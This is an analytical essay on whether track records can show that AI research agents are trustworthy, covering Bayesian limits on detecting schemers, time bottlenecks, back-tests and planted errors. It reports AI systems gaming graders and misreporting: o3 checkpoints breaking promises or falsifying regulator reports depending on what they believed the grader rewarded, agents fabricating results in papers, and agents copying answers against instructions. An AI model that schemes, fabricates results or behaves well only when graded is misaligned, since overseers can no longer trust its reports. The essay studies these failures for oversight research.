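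Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, derived how much influence a bad adviser gains from a good reputation. Morris's bad adviser always recommends the same thing, whatever the evidence. Suppose it always calls a new model safe, while a good adviser reports its evidence honestly and is right with probability γ. Let λ be the probability the decision-maker gives to the adviser being good. If the decision-maker starts out thinking the model is as likely to be safe as unsafe, then after hearing "safe" the probability that it is safe becomes

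(1 − λ + λγ) / (2 − λ)

With γ = 0.9, this is 63% when λ is 50%, 83% when λ is 90%, and 89% when λ is 99%. An adviser known to be good would raise it to 90%. A bad adviser with an excellent reputation therefore has almost as much influence as one known to be good, so it has a reason to build that reputation by behaving well first.

Morris also found that concern for reputation can make a good adviser lie. Because bad advisers say "safe" more often than good ones, a "safe" verdict lowers an adviser's reputation and an "unsafe" verdict raises it, even if the verdict later proves wrong. A good adviser that wants to be heard in future may call a safe model unsafe. If it cares enough about its reputation, its advice conveys no information. A developer could create the same incentive by making an agent's future influence depend on how cautious it appears.

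One response to the problem of stakes is to raise them gradually. Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay (2020), in *Starting small to communicate*, analysed a related game in which the decision-maker's motives are in doubt rather than the adviser's. If the possible conflict of interest is large and the decision-maker's initial reputation is bad enough, the best arrangement starts with small decisions and moves to larger ones. A biased decision-maker then has a reason to behave well, because acting on the bias would deprive it of good information on the more important decisions ahead. The greater the possible conflict, the smaller the first decisions and the faster the stakes grow.

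This supports giving research agents responsibility in steps, with two reservations. First, raising the stakes gradually in the game encourages good behaviour without quickly exposing bad motives. Atakan and colleagues find that neither party prefers to expose a biased decision-maker at the start, because useful communication would then end, whereas a developer would want to expose a scheming agent as early as possible. Second, the incentive to behave well disappears at the final decision, because no later decision depends on it. A handover may be close to a final decision if people cannot take back control afterwards.

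The comparison with Sobel's enemy is also limited, because that enemy has stable aims and plans across many meetings, while a research workforce may consist of thousands of copies that each work on one task. To behave like the enemy, the copies would have to pursue the same long-term aim, possibly without remembering one another's work. Whether a given model does this is an empirical question that a clean record may not help answer.

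### When a clean record is no evidence

Suppose that before looking at the record, a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that an agent is scheming. The agent then produces 1,000 results with no sign of sabotage. Assume that an agent that isn't scheming would always produce such a record, and let L be the probability that a schemer would. By Bayes' rule,

P(scheming | clean record) = 0.1L / (0.1L + 0.9)

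If a schemer would behave exactly like an honest agent while people are checking, L is 1 and the probability of scheming stays at 10%. The thousand results show that the agent can do good work, but not why it does.

Suppose a schemer makes a noticeable slip in one task out of 1,000, on average. Its chance of completing 1,000 tasks without slipping is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.37. After such a record, the probability of scheming falls from 10% to 0.037 / 0.937, or about 4%.

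| How often a schemer would slip | Probability of scheming after 1,000 clean results | Clean results needed to get below 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Once in 100 tasks | Less than 0.001% | About 240 |
| Once in 1,000 tasks | 3.9% | About 2,400 |
| Once in 10,000 tasks | 9.1% | About 24,000 |
| Never | 10% | No number is enough |

These figures assume that people notice every slip. If they notice only half, the probability that the AI is a schemer that slips once in 1,000 tasks is still 6.3% after 1,000 clean results.

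A developer also won't know which row applies. Suppose the original 10% probability of scheming is split evenly between schemers that slip occasionally and schemers that never do. A long clean record can rule out the first kind, but the probability of scheming never falls below 0.05 / 0.95, or about 5.3%. Running more copies of the agent would reach that floor sooner but wouldn't lower it.

Lowering the estimated probability that a model is scheming requires evidence that would differ between a schemer and an honest agent. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes evaluations for hidden misalignment that the company developed with Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems. In controlled tests, the two organisations found behaviour consistent with scheming in several companies' leading models, so a developer can't assume that the starting probability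 is negligible.

A test designed for this purpose can be worth more than a great deal of ordinary work. Imagine one that catches 80% of schemers and wrongly flags 5% of honest agents. If an agent with a 10% prior probability of scheming passes, the probability falls to

(0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.95) ≈ 2.3%

One such pass would be stronger evidence than 1,000 clean results from an agent that would slip once in 1,000 tasks. A second test would add less if the same schemers could pass both. The calculation also depends on the 80% figure, which would be too high if models behaved well because they recognised the test.

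### Learning to please the grader

Developers train models with reinforcement learning by scoring their outputs, usually with an automated grader. A model might learn to do what its developers intended, or to do whatever it believes the grader rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) calls the latter reward-seeking. The two kinds of model behave identically whenever the grader rewards what the developers intended, so developers can't use a record of graded work to tell them apart.

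Højmark and colleagues separated them by changing what models believed about the grader:

1. They generated thousands of documents, such as news articles and company memos, describing a world in which the grader rewards one kind of behaviour and another party wants the opposite.
2. They trained one copy of a model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
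3. They gave both copies the same tasks and measured how far their behaviour followed the grader's supposed preference.

Swapping the preferences matters because a model that learns only what the grader likes may infer that users like the same things. Højmark and colleagues trained the beliefs into the models because a capable model might disbelieve a statement in its instructions or recognise the statement as a test.

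The experiments began with trivial choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. The researchers tested four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in one reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. On average across 14 coding evaluations, the later versions sided more strongly with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law. This increase was clear on some evaluations and uncertain on others. When documents instead set two of these other parties against each other, the results changed much less during training.

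The next experiment tested honesty by requiring the model to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain tool, then giving it a coding task that could not be completed without that tool. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, reports how often two of the saved versions broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
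|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The later version broke its promise much less often (right-hand column), but its honesty depended far more on what it expected the grader to reward (left-hand column). In this case, someone who saw only the record of broken promises would have preferred the less trustworthy model. A second test, in which the model could avoid bad consequences by falsifying a report to regulators, showed the same pattern.

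These were intermediate versions without safety training, so the percentages don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released. The documents may also have influenced the models in ways unrelated to the grader. To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b: one to please users, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method identified the right party in most cases, although the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four evaluations.

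They also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained to exploit flaws in their graders. On one choice of coding style, the average effect of the grader's supposed preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 in another open model, Kimi K2.5. Training a model to exploit its grader seems to make it more sensitive to the grader in general, though the size of the increase differed greatly between these two models.

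A reward-seeking model may value a good score for its own sake, or it may be scheming and seek the score to protect some other aim. A track record doesn't distinguish between the two. In either case, as long as the model believes that someone is grading its work and correctly predicts what the grader wants, it behaves like a schemer that never makes a revealing mistake.

The same problem affects faults that developers have tried to fix. If a developer penalises an agent for misreporting results, the agent may stop misreporting altogether, or it may learn only that this grader checks for it. Either would produce a clean record on similar tasks. In the second case, counting the fault as removed would overstate the agent's reliability on work it expects nobody to check.

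Evidence from inside a model can help because it doesn't depend on the model's outward behaviour. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the instructions nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. Both Chen and colleagues and Kirgis and colleagues built their research agents on this model, but the figure comes from training, not from their studies, and a model can be aware of a grader without trying to please it. In Claude Fable 5, however, Anthropic found that suppressing the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its training scores.

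### A new model every few months

A developer could solve all these problems for one agent and then replace it. Anthropic published the system card (a report on a model's abilities and risks) for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and the one for Opus 4.7 in April, according to the references in the paper by Bowkis and colleagues. By 21 July, Højmark and colleagues had cited a system card for Opus 4.8. Other studies from 2026 used Opus 5.0 and Opus 5.5.

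The fastest evidence about a model can be gathered in the roughly two months before the developer releases its successor. Wen and colleagues' agents, built on Opus 4.6, did their work in five days, but Anthropic published the results in April, the same month as the system card for Opus 4.6's first successor. METR's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face appeared six weeks after the events, which is most of the time between releases. By the time people find out whether an agent's methods still work after 18 months, the developer may have released nine newer models.

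Accumulating a track record works least well for overall safety assessments. If each model leads only the assessment of its successor, no model builds a record of leading them. Five correct assessments would give the developer evidence about its research programme as a whole, but a different model would have led each one.

Some of the old evidence may still apply if the developer trains the new model in much the same way, since its behaviour may then be similar. The o3 results are a reason not to assume this, because the early and late versions came from the same training run and still responded very differently to the grader. A successor similar enough to share an agent's good habits may also share its blind spots.

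The developer's own procedures are easier to carry over, because the same reviewers can use the same monitors and rules for reporting failures whichever model did the research. But the reviewers' record shows how well they caught faults in earlier models' work, and newer models may make mistakes that are harder to see. Bowkis and colleagues expect more capable agents to design more elaborate experiments, which would make the results harder to evaluate.

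Past error rates could serve as a prior for the new model. Suppose its predecessor produced 300 clean outputs, and the developer judges each to be worth a fifth as much as an output from the new model. The old record then counts as 60 outputs, and the rule of three gives an upper limit of 5% on the new model's fault rate. Lowering that limit to 1% would take 240 clean outputs from the new model, instead of the 300 needed without the old record. If each old output were worth four-fifths of a new one, 60 clean outputs from the new model would be enough.

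There is little evidence to guide the choice of such a weight. The GPT-5.4 forecasts by Williams and colleagues were not clearly better than assuming no change from the previous model, which suggests that old rates can be a reasonable first guess. Some faults have also persisted from one model to the next, such as rerunning an experiment until it produces a lucky score. But honesty could disappear between models even if these faults remained.

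A developer could test whether a record carries over to a new model. Before examining the new model, it could use the old model's record to predict how often the new one will make each kind of mistake, then have both models do the same set of tasks. If the predictions were accurate for several successive models, the old record would deserve more weight. The developer would need many models to be confident, though. For someone with no other information, the formula from Littlewood and Strigini gives an 83% chance that a fifth prediction will succeed after four successes. The comparison would also cover only mistakes that people can recognise in both models.

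Evidence about one model should carry over more easily to the next if the two differ only slightly. A commenter on Griffin's post argued that AI progress has been rapid but continuous, and that more frequent releases make each step smaller. The plan to have each agent help align its successor relies on a similar hope.

More frequent releases also leave less time to study each model, and the smaller risks per release can add up to the same total. Suppose a developer releases six models a year, and each time there is a 5% chance that the old evidence misleads it about the new model. The chance of getting through the year without being misled is 0.95⁶, or about 74%. With twelve releases and a 2.5% risk each time, it is still about 74%. If halving the step size cut the risk by three quarters, to 1.25%, the chance would rise to 86%. Smaller steps therefore make the sequence safer only if the risk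 falls faster than the step size. Nobody has measured whether it does, and even the reader who made the argument acknowledged that progress might become much less continuous within a few years.

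## Which parts of building a record need calendar time

If each model is current for only about two months, a developer has to build its track record quickly. The developer can run thousands of copies at once, and future models may think much faster than people. How much time this saves depends on what limits the speed of each step.

### Six steps and four delays

Building a record is a cycle:

1. Agents produce research, such as a method for reducing deception.
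2. They run experiments to test it.
3. People or other AI systems review the results.
4. Everyone waits for outcomes that nobody can observe yet, such as how the method performs after wide use.
5. Developers repair the faults that have come to light, in the method or in the agent.
6. They test the repaired version, which may mean starting again from step 1.

Four things take up the time in these steps.

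| Source of delay | Example | Would more copies shorten it? | Would faster copies shorten it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking | An agent works out why a method failed | Yes, if the problem divides into separate parts | Yes |
| Computation | A training run | No, though copies can manage several runs at once if there are enough chips | No, unless they write more efficient programs |
| Human understanding | A reviewer learns enough to judge a research programme | Slightly, by preparing explanations | Slightly, for the same reason |
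| Outside events | A fault appears after six months of use | No | No |

Faster thinking shortens a chain of reasoning in which each step depends on the last, but extra copies don't. In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, a model of AI progress, AI replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable systems that each think 30 times as fast, which amounts to 900 researchers' worth of thinking. If a proof of this kind takes a person 30 days, one of the fast systems would finish it in a day, while 900 systems thinking at human speed would still need 30 days.

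In *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) argue that some problems in mathematical reasoning, physical simulation and decision-making are like this proof. They use complexity theory, the study of how much computation different problems require, to define problems whose steps can't be carried out efficiently in parallel.

### Amdahl's law

Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, gives the most that parallel labour can speed up a job that is partly serial. Let p be the share of the original time that divides perfectly among N workers. The remaining share, 1 − p, takes as long as before. The speed-up is

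S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/N)

Suppose building a record takes 12 months, and 40% of that time is serial. The serial part takes 4.8 months. The workers can split the other 7.2 months of work, so p is 0.6.

| Workers | Time needed | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 months | 1 |
| 2 | 8.4 months | 1.4 |
| 10 | 5.5 months | 2.2 |
| 100 | 4.9 months | 2.46 |
| Unlimited | 4.8 months | 2.5 |

A hundred workers already come within about two days of the limit. Real teams do worse than this, because they lose time to coordination.

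The law also assumes that the job stays the same size. A developer could instead keep the 12 months and use the extra workers to build a larger record, for example by checking 30,000 outputs rather than 300. The larger record would provide stronger evidence about faults that people can find quickly, as long as the outputs were not too closely correlated. It still wouldn't show how any method performs after 13 months.

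The limit of 2.5 holds only if the serial part runs at its original speed. If it runs k times as fast, the formula becomes

S = 1 / ((1 − p)/k + p/N)

With unlimited workers and k = 2, the programme takes 2.4 months, a fifth of the original time. In practice, the four delays would not all shrink by the same factor. The next table divides the 4.8 serial months among them using invented figures, then applies improvements one after another.

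| Situation | Thinking | Computation | Human understanding | Outside events | Total months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited parallel labour | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 4.8 |
| Agents also think 30 times as fast | 0.03 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 3.8 |
| Experiments also run twice as fast | 0.03 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 3.2 |
| People also review twice as fast | 0.03 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.2 | 2.5 |

Thinking 30 times as fast saves only a month. Unless review also became faster, people and outside events would still take 2.6 months even if thinking and computation took no time, so the programme could run at most 4.6 times its original speed.

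Economists reason similarly about research in general. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones finds that AI's effect on a field depends on what share of research tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are.

### Ideas that build on earlier ideas

One argument that alignment needs serial time is that some of the thinking can't be split among researchers. In 2022, the alignment researcher Nate Soares described a toy model in which solving alignment takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 can be divided into separate five-year pieces. The other 100 consist of four 25-year chunks, and adding people doesn't shorten a chunk.

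The four chunks can proceed side by side, so with enough people the project takes 25 years. One person would need 1,000 years, so adding people can speed it up by a factor of at most 40. If powerful AI is 26 years away, a discovery that completes all 900 years of the parallel research but brings powerful AI two years closer is a disaster in the model, because it leaves only 24 years for chunks that need 25.

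Soares chose the numbers for illustration. He expected some chunks to be serial because researchers in mathematics and physics often built on subtly flawed concepts until a new generation, trained in those concepts, found better ones. He had also seen that strong alignment researchers tended to start new lines of work instead of speeding up existing ones. He thought many people could share the work of observing how AI systems behave, but that building a theory of minds was much more serial.

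The model covers how long it takes to have the right ideas, not how long people need to establish that an idea is right or that the agent behind it is reliable. People could take years to recognise a correct theory that an agent found in a week. An agent could also build an excellent record on experiments while the theory was still decades away.

Faster thinking could shorten Soares's chunks. If a chunk consists entirely of thinking, an agent that thinks 30 times as fast as a person would finish 25 years of it in ten months. Any time spent waiting for experiments would stay the same. More researchers can also help if they try different approaches, because the search ends when the first approach succeeds, but it can't end before that approach has had the time it needs.

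### Waiting for computers

In at least one recent project, agents spent little of their time thinking. In *Athanor*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave four agents built on Claude Opus 5.5 a small language model that had received no training as an assistant. The agents had to improve its scores in six areas, including mathematics, coding and following instructions. In 104 hours, they brought it level with the version its developer had trained and released.

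The agents spent 3.6% of their time reasoning and 87% waiting for jobs to finish. A typical turn of agent work lasted four seconds, while a full evaluation took 26 minutes and a reinforcement learning job took 1.6 hours. Instant reasoning would have shortened the project by less than four hours. Adding agents would have required more chips, because jobs already occupied the chips for 93% of the available time.

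More chips would have allowed more experiments to run at once, but the steps within each experiment have to run in order. In reinforcement learning, a model writes a batch of answers and learns from them before it writes the next batch, so every step waits for the longest answer in its batch. In this project, those waits left processors almost idle for a combined 155 hours.

The training stages also had to happen in order, because each stage needed a model from the one before. The agents first trained the model on worked examples, then used reinforcement learning, then averaged several versions of the model, and finally trained the result on its own best answers. Alignment methods with several training stages have the same constraint, and so does the cycle of repairing an agent and testing it again.

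Agents can save time by skipping experiments, which makes a fast-growing record less reassuring. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), three agents wrote 117 computer science papers. All three spent most of their time on experiments, but Kimi Code took about 4 hours from start to finish, compared with 13 for Claude Code. Zhang and colleagues connect Kimi Code's speed with its high rate of fabrication. In 77% of its papers, reported results did not match the underlying files, compared with 31% for Claude Code. But longer runs did not always have fewer mismatches, since Codex took about 7 hours and had them in only 5% of its papers.

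### Using many researchers at once

Even when research isn't a single chain of steps, there may be a limit to how many researchers can usefully work on it at once. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) compares research with manufacturing. Two identical factories make twice as many goods as one, but two teams that write the same paper add little more to knowledge than one team. Extra researchers speed up progress only if they can divide the work into different useful tasks, do them at the same time and combine the results.

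Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, identifies coordination and the serial depth of experiments as two bottlenecks in AI research. More chips allow more experiments to run in parallel, but only technological advances, such as faster chips, shorten each one. Coordination matters because a million agents are useful only if they can avoid duplicating plans, learn from one another's results and combine their work.

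Trammell calls the tools and methods that ease these bottlenecks "parallelization technology". Examples include software for coordinating teams of agents and a simulator accurate enough for engineers to test many changes to a factory at once. In his model, the scarcer of research labour and the technology for using it limits the amount of effective research. If current tools can make use of only 1,000 agents, a million more add nothing until the tools improve.

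Standard economic models of automated research have no such limit. In those models, AI that improves AI research can set off an explosion of progress, because each improvement provides more research labour for the next. Trammell considers three cases in which they would otherwise predict an explosion:

| How quickly parallelization technology improves | What happens after AI automates AI research |
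|---|---|
| At least as quickly as effective research labour | The explosion happens as the standard models predict |
| More slowly than research labour, but faster than technology as a whole | The explosion still happens, but more slowly |
| Only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth | Growth may become faster, but it doesn't keep accelerating |

Nobody knows which case applies. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents the same research problem for a fixed period, to find the point at which extra agents mostly duplicate work. He also points out that automation could speed up research without adding more agents, for instance if AI researchers develop better judgement or think in more varied ways. Copies of a model currently share many biases, and he compares them to a hundred Einsteins, who might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein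 and one Bohr.

Small experiments of the kind he proposes show diminishing returns. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, set agents 12 long tasks, such as speeding up programs and formalising a mathematical proof. A program scored every attempt and kept the best. Twenty independent agents achieved between 60% and 94% of the improvement that about 100 achieved. When agents shared notes as a single team, 100 agents did worse than 64 on all four tasks where the researchers compared them. Ten separate teams of ten usually did best.

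Part of the pattern is statistical. If scores follow a normal distribution, the best of 10 attempts is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 about 2.5, and the best of 1,000 about 3.2. Each tenfold increase in agents therefore raises the expected best score by less than the one before.

Still, parallel labour can sometimes replace calendar time. On one machine-learning task, Wang, Chen and colleagues found that doubling an agent's session from 6 to 12 hours raised the average score by only 0.7 points. Having two agents work together for 6 hours instead raised it by 5.4 points.

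The benefit of running agents in parallel depends on the task. In *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026), four parallel agents did better than one on three of four tasks. They did no better on the fourth, nanochat-autoresearch, in which agents try to improve the training of a small language model.

Extrapolating from a few agents to millions is also unsafe. *AIRA_2* (2026), a paper on AI research agents, fits a formula for performance to runs with one to eight subagents over 72 hours. In the formula, performance approaches perfection as the number of subagents grows, however short the run. Under Amdahl's law, by contrast, the serial part of a task takes just as long with unlimited workers. The researchers built the first assumption into the formula before fitting it, so the fit can't show which assumption is right for very large numbers of subagents.

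A track record measures how often research is wrong, while all these experiments measure how good it is. Choosing the best of 100 attempts doesn't make the other 99 more reliable.

Trammell's argument also applies to checking research, which might fall into a different case from producing it. If developers learn to coordinate a million researchers but can usefully employ only a thousand reviewers, most of the additional research will go unchecked.

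New models could arrive faster than reviewers can study them, even if research can't be perfectly parallelized. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) considers two obstacles to very rapid progress: a fixed supply of computing power, which limits how many experiments can run at once, and the time needed to train each generation of models. It concludes that automated research could still speed up progress significantly.

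### Time for people to understand

How long people need to check research depends heavily on the kind of work. Wen and colleagues verified their agents' methods in far less time than it would have taken to invent them. Greenblatt expects some of the work that matters most for a handover to be slower to check. In Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, he argues that people may need many months or even years to check a project equivalent to several years of human work if it involves messy conceptual reasoning and a great deal of context.

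Greenblatt offers no measurements of review time to support this judgement, but it follows from the plausible premise that in some fields checking an argument is not much easier than constructing it. For example, a reviewer of a new theory of agency may have to think through most of the alternatives that the author rejected.

Greenblatt is less concerned about the length of the tests themselves, and suggests that a developer could spare the time for a trial a fifth as long as the period agents will work without supervision after a handover. If that period is five months, the trial would last one month. At 50 times human speed, the agents would do about four years of work in that month, and people would then have to judge its quality.

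He applies Amdahl's law to the same problem by comparing agents that work 20 times as fast as people with agents that work 500 times as fast. Suppose people need three months to understand and verify the work, and the agents' share would take 20 months at human speed. The whole process then takes four months with the slower agents and three months and about a day with the faster ones, so making the agents 25 times as fast shortens it by only about a quarter.

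Hiring more reviewers helps when they can divide the work, as when ten people each check a tenth of the code. Judging whether a research programme supports its conclusion is harder to divide, because someone has to understand how all the parts fit together. Agents could write summaries to speed this up, but reviewers would need a way to know that the summaries were accurate and left out nothing important.

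Training new reviewers also takes time. *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* notes that a scientist needs years of training to work independently, and that finding people willing to review a paper can now take months. Automation may make qualified reviewers scarcer. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) argues that people gain the expertise to check work by doing routine work themselves. If firms give all the routine work to agents, fewer people will become experts.

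A developer could save time by reviewing less thoroughly, but that can change the verdict. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, an automated reviewer that saw only the manuscripts gave Claude Code's papers an average score of 5.45 out of 10, about the same as human submissions to a leading conference. When AI reviewers could also inspect the code and logs, the average fell by 0.85. Two of the researchers then examined every paper and its files and found none good enough for a top conference.

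### Waiting for outside events

Some evidence doesn't exist yet, so even unlimited reviewers could not examine it. Catalini and colleagues use the term feedback latency for the time before people can tell whether an outcome was right. It is a few milliseconds for an error that a compiler catches, and years for an investment in a start-up. In their model,

cost of verification = wage × feedback latency / reviewer's experience

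Suppose people learn whether one method works after a day, and whether another works after a year. All else equal, the second method costs 365 times as much to verify, because the reviewer is responsible for undiscovered errors for the whole year, even without working on it all that time. When verification costs more than anyone will pay, firms have a reason to use the agents' work without verifying it.

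Experience lowers the cost of verification in this model because an expert can foresee some outcomes. An investor who has watched hundreds of start-ups may recognise a hopeless one in an hour. But experts charge more, and verification becomes more expensive if their pay rises faster than their speed.

The argument that experience can replace waiting is weaker for alignment. Investors gain foresight by seeing how earlier investments turned out, but nobody has seen how deploying a superhuman AI system turns out. An expert's early verdict is also a prediction, and it isn't yet known whether it is correct.

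More use of a model can make some outside events happen sooner. A fault that affects one conversation in a million occurs about once every ten days if there are 100,000 conversations a day, and about ten times a day if there are ten million. But if a fault appears only after someone has used the model for six months, adding users can't shorten that wait.

Institutions cause further delays. *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* gives ethics approval for research on people and legal agreements for sharing data as examples of processes that take many months. A study of how a model affects its users could need both. Institutions could shorten these delays by changing their procedures, but no change in procedure can shorten a study that requires six months of use.

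### How much of the process is serial

Most of the work of building a track record doesn't have to take a fixed amount of time. Agents can produce research, run separate experiments and try to reproduce one another's results at the same time. In the weak-to-strong study, they fitted 800 hours of research into five days. People can also check different outputs at the same time, and wider use can reveal a rare fault sooner.

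It is easier to defend the weaker claim that a few steps must happen one after another and so set a minimum time for the whole process. That minimum is the time taken by the longest chain of dependent steps, which project planners call the critical path. It is usually less than the sum of all the delays, because some of them overlap.

Suppose a developer repairs an agent three times. Each round takes two weeks of training and testing, followed by two weeks of human review. The developer then monitors the final version for six months to check for faults that are slow to appear. The whole process takes about nine months, however many copies of the agent are available.

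Now suppose a serious fault appears in the final version after five months of watching. The developer needs another month to repair it and then has to watch the new version for six months, because the old observations don't show whether the repair holds or has side effects. The total rises to 15 months. Watching several different versions from the start could save some of that time, but not if they all had the same fault.

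Work on industrial research suggests that a few rounds may provide most of the benefit. Scherer (2011), in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, compared trying several approaches at once with trying them one after another. Combining the two was more profitable, but allowing more than two rounds made little further difference. Scherer measured profit, however, and a developer looking for a rare and dangerous fault might have good reason to continue for longer.

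The strong claim is most nearly true of overall safety assessments. Under the plan to have each agent help align its successor, each model is assessed before it works on the next one, so the assessments have to happen in order. More agents could write more assessments of the same model, but those would all turn out right or wrong together.

If a developer assesses a new model every two months, the fifth assessment comes eight months after the first. If it then takes a year to learn whether an assessment was right, the developer will have results for all five 20 months after the first assessment, when it will be assessing its eleventh model.

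## Ways to get the evidence sooner

Developers can sometimes find out sooner whether an agent was right. They can ask it questions whose answers people already know, plant faults and record where they are, or use AI labour to check research instead of producing more of it. Each method removes a particular delay but relies on assumptions that can fail.

### Back-tests

A back-test uses past questions whose answers the tester knows and the agent doesn't. Josh Clymer proposed one for automated researchers in *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to*. Developers would leave everything written after 2020 out of a model's training data, then see whether the agent could forecast later events better than people and rediscover the main results of major research fields. For alignment research, they would measure how much of the held-out work from 2020 to 2025 the agent could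 rediscover.

This removes the wait for outside events. An agent could forecast what would happen over 18 months, and the tester could score the forecasts the same afternoon. A set of 137 forecasts would be enough to detect ten-point overconfidence. The tester also has hindsight that no supervisor had in 2020, so the agent can get credit for a conclusion that most experts would have rejected at the time.

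Developers could back-test safety assessments. They could give an agent only the evidence that existed before an older model's release, ask it to predict how often the model would misbehave, and compare the prediction with what happened. One test case could be GPT-5.4's calculator hacking, which OpenAI's researchers underestimated by a factor of 21. But the comparison would cover only faults that someone has since noticed. If an old model had schemed without being caught, the tester would wrongly mark a reassuring assessment as correct.

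#### When the answer leaks

The main threat to a back-test is leakage, which happens when the model's training data contains the answer. An agent that remembers a paper can appear to rediscover it. Removing the paper from the training data may not help, because later papers summarise its findings and other people's code uses them.

Suppose an agent answers 40 of 100 questions correctly. If it remembered nine of those answers, it worked out 31 of the other 91, or 34%. If it remembered 30, it worked out 10 of the other 70, or 14%.

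Researchers can estimate the size of a leak by making the real work impossible and checking how often models still produce the answer. In *ReplicationBench* (2025), agents try to reproduce results from astrophysics papers. When the researchers took away the tools for running code and asked the models to guess, the models recalled the answer less than 9% of the time, though the researchers caution that the true leak could be larger. When they left the key numbers visible in the papers, some agents copied them against instructions and raised their scores by 15 to 20% or more.

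Another check is to compare a model's performance on questions from before and after its training cutoff. *FIRE-Bench* (2026), which tests whether agents can rediscover published findings, made this comparison on tasks of similar difficulty and found no consistent advantage on the older ones. The groups of tasks were small and the cutoff dates approximate, so this is evidence against a large leak of answers into the training data, but not against a small one.

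The safest questions concern results published after a model's training data ends, but the newest models have the fewest of these. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compares the research ideas of AI agents with those in papers from 2026. It includes current models because today's AI scientists run on them, even though those models might have seen some of the papers. It also includes two models from 2025 whose training data ended too early to include any of them.

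A developer could avoid the trade-off by training a special version of its current model on only old data. This would take another training run, and the results would describe the special version, not the model the developer plans to use. A commenter on Clymer's proposal also argued that the agent must not be able to tell original research from work that people already know how to judge, and that keeping it that ignorant might severely limit its ability to do research. For example, an agent that knew of nothing after 2020 would have to study modern language models without having read about them.

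Even without leakage, a rediscovery test rewards agents for finding what people found. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) describes 50 research runs in which agents tried to recover findings from papers the researchers had withheld. The researchers note that agents may make important discoveries missing from the original papers. In alignment, experts also still dispute much of the conceptual work from 2020 to 2025, so hindsight helps testers least with that work, where it would matter most.

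*TruthInsightBench* (2026) tests whether agents can re-establish scientific claims from old datasets. It also suggests a variation closer to a real forecast, in which the tester would release a second dataset only after the agent had recorded its discovery and the criteria for confirming it. An agent that remembered the published conclusion could still pass, but one that had found a chance pattern in the first dataset probably would not.

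### Research that nobody published

Leakage is less likely if the answer has never been public. In his Redwood Research essay on deferring to AI systems, Greenblatt notes that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Center on Long-Term Risk have unpublished conceptual research. He thinks this research may resemble the hardest-to-check work that developers want to automate. Developers could test whether agents reproduce the findings or improve on them.

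Physicists have tried this on a larger scale. *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (Kagan-Kans, 2026) describes how Suvrat Raju, a theoretical physicist in Bengaluru, collected problems based on colleagues' unpublished results. Each problem would take a leading expert about a day. In September 2026, the best models could solve about 60% of them. By the time Raju's team had finished the full set, GPT-6 Astra could solve nearly 90%.

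The team then gave Astra the human solutions and asked it to explain its mistakes. According to *数学已被AI攻陷，物理学还能撑多久？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, Astra replied that several of the mistakes were in the human solutions. The physicists checked and agreed, and Astra's score rose to 49 out of 50.

They could settle the dispute because the problems were well-defined calculations. If an agent disagreed with an unpublished argument about the nature of agency, there might be no comparable way to find out who was right. Agreement would also prove less, since few outsiders have examined the argument, and the agent and the institute could have made the same mistake.

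The supply of test problems is another limit. Raju began in May and published in October, so the test took longer to build than the roughly two months between some recent model releases. Contributors had to either give up publishing their results elsewhere or do a small research project for the test. Raju doesn't plan a second edition, because colleagues have already contributed their hardest problems.

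Each question may also be usable only once, because running the test can reveal the question to the company whose model is being tested. When OpenAI announced its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, a dispute arose over unpublished work by outside mathematicians. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) describes the wider issue as whether researchers can safely use AI companies' tools on unpublished discoveries. Whatever happened in that case, institutes with private alignment research would want firm rules about who can see their questions and whether anyone can train models on them.

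### Planted errors

Back-tests and unpublished results measure how good the agent is. A developer also needs to know how good its reviewers are, because a clean record means little if they miss most faults. The developer can test them by planting faults in research papers and counting how many they catch. This takes days or weeks, whereas natural faults may take months to be discovered.

Suppose a developer plants 40 faults among 300 papers, and reviewers who don't know where they are find 24. The estimated detection rate is 24/40, or 60%. If the reviewers also find nine faults the developer didn't plant, there were probably about 9/0.6 = 15 of those in total, and the reviewers missed about six.

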